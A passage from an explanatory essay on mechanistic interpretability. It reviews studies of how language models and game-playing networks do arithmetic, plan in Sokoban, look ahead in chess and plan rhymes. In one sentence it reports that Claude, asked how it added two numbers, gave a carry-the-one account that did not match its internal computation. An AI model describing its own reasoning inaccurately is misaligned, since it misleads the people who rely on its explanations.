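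Arithmetic is a good test because exact methods for it are well known. A network might learn something like the column method taught in schools, or memorise the sums in its training text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that four language models did neither. The models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3) are small and old by the standards of 2026, but the study is still the main evidence for this view.

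### Finding the parts that do the arithmetic

All four models are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, followed by a set of neurons that works on each position separately. At the last position, the model scores every possible next token and outputs the one with the highest score. Llama3-8B treats any number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to answer "226 − 68 =" in a single step, without written working.

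To find the components responsible, Nikankin's group used activation patching:

1. Run the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and record what every component puts out.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one component with the recorded one.
3. Measure how far the probability of the right answer, 158, falls and how far that of the other problem's answer, 38, rises.
4. Repeat this for every component and average the results over many pairs of problems.

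With *P* for a probability before the replacement and *P*\* for the same probability after it, the importance of a component is

*E* = ½ [ (*P*\*(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P*\*(158)) / *P*\*(158) ].

Suppose that replacing one layer's output cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first fraction is 2 and the second is 1, so *E* is 1.5. A component that plays no part in the calculation scores about zero.

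Very few attention heads mattered, and these copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where neurons in the middle and late layers produced the answer. The researchers then kept only the important components and replaced every other component's output with its average over many arithmetic problems. The remaining circuit retained 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep performance high. Each of the four operations relied on a partly different set.

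### How the rules vote

A neuron's incoming weights determine which problems activate it, and its outgoing weights determine which answers it makes more likely. In Llama3-8B, one neuron in layer 24 is strongly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those numbers. Other neurons respond to the remainder when a number is divided by a value such as 2 or 5, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the numbers in the problem, for example whenever the first is even. These neurons often supply information to later layers without raising the scores of particular answers.

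None of these rules can single out 158, but together they can. In this simplified example, three invented rules each give one point to every answer they fit:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

There are far more real neurons, and their votes differ in strength. Nikankin and colleagues sorted them with a program that took the problems each neuron responded to most strongly and compared them with the problems a proposed rule covers. If more than 60 per cent matched, the program counted the neuron as following that rule. It classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

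The researchers then removed rules by switching off neurons. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type covers by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy did not collapse, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. In a second test, they switched off neurons whose rules applied to each problem. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

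On average, more rules applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, so a lack of rules did not cause its errors. However, the rules' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

Saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training show that the final set of rules built up gradually. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic already depended on such rules for its accuracy, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier mechanism. One plausible reason is that training keeps any change that improves the score a little. A rule that narrows down the answer improves the score immediately, whereas half of an exact method may not improve it at all.

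### Rough rules that make an exact method

Later work suggests that the rules may be more organised than the word "bag" implies. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a stored table of one-digit sums to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

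*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) lists this account among the alternatives to a bag of heuristics, but it could equally be an example of one. Each pathway is a simple rule that ignores most of the information. Yet if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, combining it with the last digit always gives the exact answer.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude gave a different explanation, saying that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The rule for 6 and 9 is more than a memorised answer, because it was also active in texts that contain no written sum. For example, it helped Claude predict that volume 36 of a journal was published in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the rule for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

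Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single method for addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number by its size along a line and by its position on several circles, like the hands of several clocks. The circles complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles:

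| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, less full turns | Number at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 (the last digit) |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The period-100 circle would be enough if the model could read angles precisely. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so the faster circles help to separate them.

As a test, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with one number changed and then restored the original number inside the network. Restoring the network's own internal state raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.3 points, while restoring only the part described by the line and circles raised it by up to 7.2. The researchers could not isolate the step that turns two sets of angles into their sum, and they accept that the models may also use other methods.

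The two descriptions can fit the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like an isolated heuristic, but a group of neurons that covers all the last digits functions as a circle with period 10. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identified groups of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. In one layer, 28 neurons (about 0.2 per cent) accounted for most of the layer's contribution to addition, and they fell into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86 per cent.

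The same neurons helped with months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model computed 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. So this mechanism is small, regular and general, but it covers one stage of one kind of problem in one model. Nobody has yet explained how the model gets from 14 to February.

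Deqing Fu and colleagues report in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) that different language models all develop periodic representations of numbers. They also report that whether these representations separate numbers cleanly depends on the training data, the design of the network, how it splits numbers into tokens and the training algorithm. The precision of the representations seems to matter for accuracy. In *Close enough?* (2026), Michal Štefánik and colleagues could predict how accurately models do arithmetic from how closely the models' representations of the answer follow the ideal waves.

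Naganna and colleagues found that three Llama models use many of the same neurons for a sum whether it appears in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. When a model solved a problem in one form but not another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons are activated, not from a separate circuit for each form. But these late neurons help to write the answer, so copying their activity may just transfer the right answer, and the original fault could lie much earlier, for example in how the model reads the word problem. The labels were also less stable than the neurons, since on average only 31 per cent of the shared neurons in the largest model had exactly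 the same labels in all three forms.

### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

The clearest case of a network relying on a few fallible cues is in comparing quantities. An exact method would compare 110 cm with 1.2 m by converting them to the same unit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether seven language models instead combine two cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. The cues conflict here, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre.

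The models were accurate when one quantity was much larger than the other and made many errors when the two were close. The researchers tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer, using different information each time. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths:

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained, all pairs | Variation explained, close pairs |
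|---|---|---|
| True ratio of the two quantities | 69% | 2% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
| All the heuristic cues tested | 89% | 69% |

The 2 per cent is low partly because the true ratio hardly varies among the close pairs, in which the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller. But this does not explain why two crude cues predict the preferences so well, including the mistakes. The researchers also altered the parts of the network's internal state that corresponded to the differences in number and unit. This steered the answers more reliably than altering the parts that corresponded to each quantity on a common scale.

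Sasaki and colleagues say only that the two cues explain the models better than the alternatives they tried, and they have not ruled out a more complicated method. Still, a weighted combination of two cues is close to what the psychologists study, and much smaller than the bag of rules for arithmetic.

### Board positions and graphs

In Othello, a player places a piece so that a straight line of the opponent's pieces lies between it and another of the player's own, then flips the pieces in between. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained only on lists of random legal moves. It predicts which moves are legal next, and earlier research showed that it builds an internal representation of the board to do so. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues studied how it builds that representation and published an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, in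 2024.

The researchers found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably now belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors. Other neurons detect the patterns that make a move legal. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and for about 75 per cent of them the researchers found a neuron in one of three later layers that detected the pattern almost perfectly. Some neurons mainly track how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are rarely available early on.

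Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of only 1.5 points. Such a small effect is expected if many rules contribute to each prediction, but it is weak evidence about any one rule. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of the legal move by about 15 points, perhaps because training rewarded the network for spreading its predictions evenly over all the legal moves.

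Othello-GPT's top prediction is an illegal move about one time in 10,000, an error that a short program following the rules of the game would never make. But the network could not run the obvious version of that program, which updates the board after each move, up to 60 times, because it has only eight layers in which to work out the whole position. It has to do many computations in parallel, and local rules are a natural way to do that. The evidence does not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

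Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, compared trained networks with networks that run a known algorithm exactly. They studied graph neural networks, which pass information between linked points, on three standard tasks. Breadth-first search visits a starting point's neighbours, then their neighbours. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest routes by repeatedly improving its estimates of distance. For breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, they also set a network's weights by hand to run the algorithm. About 500 weights were enough for Bellman–Ford.

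| Algorithm | Average accuracy of trained networks on larger graphs |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% |

On graphs of the sizes used in training, the networks were about 99 per cent accurate even at depth-first search. The drop to 12 per cent on larger graphs shows that the depth-first search networks had learned something tied to the training sizes. The networks for the other two tasks did much better on larger graphs, but their internal steps resembled the hand-built versions only at the beginning. Accuracy was therefore not a good guide to whether a network worked in the intended way.

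The hand-built networks show that a network could implement the exact procedures, but training did not produce them. The trained networks may have learned a different algorithm, so this result does not show that they are bags of heuristics. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that training tends to produce procedures that can run in parallel in a few steps. This would explain the failure on depth-first search, which is hard to parallelise, and it is consistent with the Othello results.

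### What would count against the view

The boldest version is in a 2024 essay by a writer called Sodium on the forum LessWrong, cited in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Sodium's heuristics hypothesis is that everything a neural network computes can be usefully modelled as a bag of heuristics, which are simple, local functions learned from the training data. Heuristics in later layers can use the results of earlier ones. In Sodium's account, a network copes with new situations by combining its heuristics in new ways.

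As Sodium admits, any computation fits this description if the number of rules is unlimited. A million rules of the form "if the numbers are 226 and 68, vote for 294" would add any two numbers below 1,000 perfectly. A different million could reproduce any pattern of mistakes instead. If rules can also use each other's results, they can act as the logic gates of a computer, which can run any program. Then even a network that plans ahead, the subject of the fifth view, would count as a bag of heuristics.

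A dispute about simple ciphers shows the difficulty. GPT-4 is unusually good at decoding text with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet, a popular way of hiding spoilers online, so it seems to have a special rule for that case. But it is also better at small shifts than at most large ones, which critics took as evidence of step-by-step reasoning. Sodium replied that the model might have a rule for shifting one place and a limited ability to repeat it. That may be true, but the view that networks are collections of simple rules can be adjusted to fit both results, so it doesn't predict either.

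Sodium therefore relies on a narrower claim, that people will be able to understand the rules. One critic objected that a logic gate is easy to understand but a computer built from billions of them is not. Sodium answered that AI tools can help explain the rules and that only a few should matter at any one time. Nobody can test this without a number for "a few". Another reader proposed numerical limits, for instance that each rule should depend on fewer than five earlier rules and affect fewer than five later ones. The exact figures are arbitrary, but with any fixed limit an experiment could at least show the claim to be false.

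The bag of rules also needs a size limit. Llama3-8B has 3,200 important neurons for subtraction, and there are about half a million subtraction problems with numbers up to 1,000 and no negative answers, so the model cannot have a separate neuron for each problem. But one neuron has thousands of weights and can hold more than one rule, so description length would be a fairer measure than a count of neurons. If the rules and their exceptions take nearly as many bits to write down as a table of the model's answers, they explain very little.

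A reader of the Othello report suggested that a bag of rules differs from an algorithm in having no short recipe that generates it. A standard circuit for adding binary numbers looks like a heap of unrelated local checks, and it works only for numbers of one length. It counts as an algorithm because a short recipe generates the right circuit for every length. By this test, the Othello patterns may come close to an algorithm, since a single rule of the game generates all 1,036 of them. The 28 addition neurons also follow a regular scheme. The irregular ranges that Nikankin and colleagues found look more like a bag of rules, because nobody has found a short recipe for them.

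The tests on arithmetic also leave open how the rules combine. If each rule only adds to the scores of certain answers, removing two rules should lower the right answer's score by the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. The drops should not add up this way if later rules depend on earlier ones, in which case the network would be doing something more structured than adding separate contributions. The tests can't distinguish these cases because they measured how many answers changed from right to wrong, not how much the scores fell.

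The most convincing test is to predict mistakes on new problems. Sasaki and colleagues define a cue as heuristic only if a decision based on it alone would sometimes be wrong, so their account can be used to predict where errors should occur. The Othello researchers planned to rebuild their network by hand from the rules they had found. If the copy made the same rare illegal moves as the original, it would be hard to argue that the rules were only a convenient description.

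### Looking where the light is good

Simple rules are also easier to find than complicated structures, as Sodium concedes. Nikankin and colleagues drew up their list of rules by picking out patterns in the neurons' activity that made sense to people, which they name as a limitation. With a threshold of 60 per cent, up to two fifths of a neuron's strongest responses can fall outside the rule assigned to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for lines and circles in some of the same models and found them, so what researchers look for evidently influences what they report.

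The choice of tasks adds to the bias. Most of these studies use problems that a model answers in one step, and the arithmetic circuits come only from problems the model solved correctly. A model that writes out its reasoning can use the result of one step in the next, so it could follow a long procedure even if each step relied on a bag of heuristics.

The removal tests partly address this worry. When a small set of neurons preserves most of the performance and accuracy collapses without them, a large undiscovered mechanism elsewhere is unlikely. This is good evidence about which neurons the network relies on, but much weaker evidence that a list of separate rules is the best description of how those neurons work.

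### Simple rules without frugal decisions

A rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180" ignores most of the information in the problem, but the decision as a whole is not frugal. Take-the-best usually needs only a few cues, whereas a transformer of this kind computes all its neurons for every token, including the great majority that contribute nothing to the sum. Hundreds of the others jointly influence the answer. The decision therefore resembles a weighted sum of very many cues, much as one would expect from the third view.

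It is fast, however, because the neurons in a layer can work at the same time, so adding rules to a layer need not add steps. Training rarely penalises using more neurons, so the first view gives no reason to expect frugal decisions here.

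## Fifth view: training also produces general procedures such as look-ahead

Researchers who hold the fifth view accept that networks contain many heuristics, but argue that training can also produce a single procedure that gives the right answer in cases the training data never included. They claim only that such procedures exist, so a few well-documented examples are enough to support the view.

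### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like the hours on a clock, which start again after a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do it with the numbers 0 to 112, so that 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the networks on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible problems and tested them on the rest.

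The network they studied most closely adds by rotation. The procedure is easier to follow with only seven numbers, where 5 + 4 gives 9 − 7 = 2:

1. Turn each number into an angle. One step is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7.
2. Add the angles and drop any full turns. The sum is 462.9 − 360 = 102.9 degrees, which is the angle of 2.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and this sum. The cosine is 1 if the angles match and smaller if they do not.
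4. Do the same on another circle, for example one where each step is twice as large, and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding the second circle increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, the runner-up on any single circle scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network uses five circles, and because the runner-up differs between circles, only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

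The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using the rule cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching rule for sines. Nanda and colleagues isolated the step that adds the angles in this network, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not do in the much larger language models where they found similar circles. Nanda and colleagues also found little sign of any other mechanism. When they deleted everything from the network's output except the components belonging to the five circles, its error fell by 70 per cent, and deleting any one of the five raised it considerably. When they removed the sines and cosines of the sum from the neurons' output, the network did worse than random guessing.

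The procedure appeared late. The network soon got all its training problems right but failed on most others. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. To see what happened in the meantime, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did using only the five circles, and how well it did on its training problems without them.

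| Passes through the training data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training problems and made no use of the five circles |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method formed and gradually took over on the training problems, but answers to unseen problems did not improve |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappeared, and accuracy on unseen problems shot up |

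The improvement looked sudden because the remaining memorisation masked a method that had been forming for thousands of training passes. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, probably caused the switch. It favours the rotation method because that method solves the training problems with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never switched, and with enough training data there was no delay. Weight decay acts rather like the description-length penalty in the first view, but here it favoured an exact method over a collection of special cases.

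Networks trained on modular multiplication convert it into addition, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026). They had seemed to lack such a tidy method because they appeared to use all frequencies at once. The paper attributes this appearance to the mathematical tool researchers had used to look for patterns, which suits addition but not multiplication. In arithmetic with seven numbers, for example, where multiples of 7 are dropped, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. To multiply 6 by 4, one adds the exponents to get 7, drops a full cycle of 6, and gets 3¹ = 3, which is also what remains of 24 after subtracting 21. This bears on the fourth view, because the failure to find a short recipe behind the irregular number ranges in Llama's arithmetic neurons may only mean that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing.

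*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same delayed improvement and the same trigonometry in a network that generates images. But the task does not fully determine the procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier research in which different training settings led to different circuits even for modular addition.

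These networks are tiny and do only one task, and their method is general only in that it works for every pair of numbers up to 112. It also doesn't involve choosing between actions. A system that looks ahead has to work out what would happen if it took different actions, and the best evidence for that comes from games.

### How a network plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network that became very good at the game. They gave it no description of the rules and no search program. It earned points for putting boxes on targets and finishing the puzzle, and lost a tenth of a point for each step.

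The network runs its three layers three times before every move. It solves more puzzles if it has to stand still for a few steps at the start, which lets it process the same board more times. This looks like planning, but heuristics that improve with repetition could have the same effect.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of this design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To detect plans, they trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction. Probes given the network's memory did far better than probes given only the board,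 so the network must have computed much of this information itself.

When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They also became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the plans became readable.

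The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's memory to make it plan the long one. Alterations in the last layer worked in 98.8 per cent of attempts for the player's route and 80.6 per cent for a box's. Random changes of similar size worked in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively. The plans therefore guide the moves.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to explain how the weights of such a network build a plan. Its memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one cell for every square of the board. Many channels stand for a direction. A high value in a "right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right. A plan develops as follows:

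1. Some weights detect the boxes and targets and switch on cells next to them.
2. Others extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it cannot continue.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last part. A different route can then grow from an earlier square.
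4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

When a path from a box meets a path from a target, the network has a complete route.

Each of these operations is as simple and local as the rules in Othello-GPT. Together they form a general procedure because the network applies the same weights repeatedly at every square, so they can find a route through an arrangement of walls that never occurred in training. A bag of heuristics would need some other way to handle the new arrangement. The difference between the fourth and fifth views is therefore partly one of scale, since a search can consist entirely of simple rules.

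Several tests support this account. Erasing the information that the 59 route-storing channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. When the researchers reversed the negative values at a wall, the network planned a route straight through it. Four other networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and weights. But the account is incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels or explain why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

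The search also relies on a heuristic. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes, but nothing in its memory seems to represent length. It takes the shorter route because that route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by filling in most of a 7-square route and a 13-square route in advance, leaving two squares to go on each. The network took the 13-square route, whose signal was stronger when it arrived. If it had been comparing lengths, it would have taken the 7-square route.

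The network was trained only on 10-by-10 grids, including the outer walls. Its procedure can solve a zigzag puzzle on grids up to 15 by 15, but no larger. A planning program written by a person would take longer on a larger board but would otherwise work as before. In the network, the signal fades as a path gets longer and is too weak to continue after 10 to 15 squares, because training made the weights just strong enough for the distances in the training puzzles.

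Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2. The network then solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares, and another puzzle on a grid of 40 by 40. With much stronger signals, plans got stuck in loops and could no longer backtrack. If the network had memorised local tricks for small boards, turning up a few of its weights should not have helped it on large ones. Its method was therefore general, though the range of board sizes it could handle was limited.

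How far the finding extends to other networks is less certain. This design suits the game because its memory is laid out like the board and its layers run repeatedly. But Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call their network a learned optimiser, though this leaves open whether such planning implies a goal.

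### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. The network suggests promising moves, and the program examines what could follow. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that processes each position in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Developers had trained it to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so developing some substitute for search would have helped it in training.

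Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that have one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to the square h4 and delivers checkmate. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

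Leela handles each square of the board as a separate token, so the researchers could test this directly. They changed a detail of the position that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied Leela's internal activity for one square at a time from the changed position into the original one. Around the tenth layer, replacing the activity for the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the squares of the first move and the changed detail, the largest drop from any other square averaged only 0.55.

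One attention head often copies information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this connection, one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, was enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A probe could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

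These results are strong evidence that the network uses information about later moves to choose the first. They do not show that it compares different lines of play, which is what chess players usually mean by searching. The puzzles were also unusual. Many begin with a sacrifice that the opponent captures, and the effects were weaker in the others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

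### Solutions that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined what happens to the results of this look-ahead. They adapted a technique called the logit lens, which shows the answer a network would give if its later layers were skipped. Playing the moves read from the first layer gives a rating of about 600, compared with about 1,100 for the twelfth layer and almost 2,300 for the last. Before the last layer, the top-ranked move often follows familiar rules of thumb. In one puzzle, it is a capture in the early layers, then a check in later ones, and finally the correct sacrifice.

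In other puzzles, the winning move ranks first in a middle layer, but the network outputs a different one. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles with the same filters that yielded 23,601 solved ones. To exclude lucky hits, they required the network to find the rest of the winning sequence when given the first move. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

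Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, the same attention head passed on the information, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ahead after the last attention step, so only the final set of neurons could have caused the mistake.

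The discarded solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers used formulas from another chess program to score each layer's preferred moves on measures such as the safety of the player's king and the threats from the opponent. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while late layers favoured safety. When the researchers altered the activity of the next-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

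This suggests that look-ahead and a heuristic both contribute to the score of each move. Suppose that look-ahead adds 3 points to a sacrifice and a general preference for safe play subtracts 4. The sacrifice then loses to a quiet move with a score of zero, even though look-ahead has correctly identified it as winning. If the preference for safety subtracted only 2 points, the sacrifice would rank first. The example shows how a network can contain a working search and still make mistakes typical of a heuristic. Neither the fourth view nor the fifth fully describes Leela, because its output seems to combine several rules, one of which uses look-ahead.

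The preference for safety is a heuristic in the strict sense, because it penalises a risky move whether or not the risk pays off. It is probably a good heuristic, since most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad, and the last layer, which discards the solutions, raises the network's overall rating by about 600 points. Puzzles are a harsh test because their authors look for positions in which the natural move is wrong.

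The training objective did not cause these failures. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally supplies Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it ranked the correct move first in 99.4 per cent of them. The network would have learned to play the winning moves if these positions had come up in training. Probably they never came up, and the network applied a preference that had worked well in other positions.

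About three quarters of the winning moves give check, and the middle layers favour aggressive moves, so a crude rule that favours attack would solve some of these puzzles without look-ahead. To test this explanation, the researchers cut the single connection that carries information about the third move. Among the puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the right move was still ahead in the next-to-last layer, the move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent. In the others, look-ahead may have affected the output through other connections, or a heuristic may have been enough.

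The 71.7 per cent figure is also less specific than it seems, because making the network play less safely helps with puzzles in general, including some where there was no solution to recover. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had previously got right. It gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that it had solved before. The experiment supports the claim that a preference for safety holds the network back in many puzzles, but it can't show that look-ahead had found the answer in each of them.

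### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models produce one token at a time, so they could write a rhyming poem by improvising each line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "a starving rabbit".

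The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity that tend to have one recognisable meaning. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Interventions at other positions had no effect. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases, usually in a sentence where the word made sense.

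So the final word influences the words before it, which pure improvisation cannot explain. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a test that works for other tasks. To count as planning, a feature must represent a specific later token. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the text. If a feature represents the later token but affects the output only immediately before the model writes that token, the model counts as improvising.

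No feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, met the test's conditions for planning. Given the same line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues about sound and meaning combined to select it. The line still rhymed well, so a reader could not tell from the poem alone whether the model had planned it.

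The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Eight tokens before the model wrote the "1", a feature for that token was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed. Out of 60 tasks the model could solve, the test classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvising, and was inconclusive for the other 36. Nainani and colleagues found no rule that predicts which method the model will use. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares more language models and describes planning circuits that resemble those in Claude.

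A version of Gemma that had not been trained to follow instructions solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often also planned, but for the wrong token. In one task, features for the right continuation competed with features for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign produced the right program. Training the model to follow instructions seems to have improved its choice of plans without creating its ability to plan.

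This kind of planning is more modest than the planning in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it evaluates its plans by their consequences. The rhyme experiments show that the model picks a target and writes towards it, but not that it considers where each candidate would lead before choosing one. A simple rule such as "find a common word that sounds like the end of the last line" could supply the target.

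### Written reasoning as a chain of simple steps

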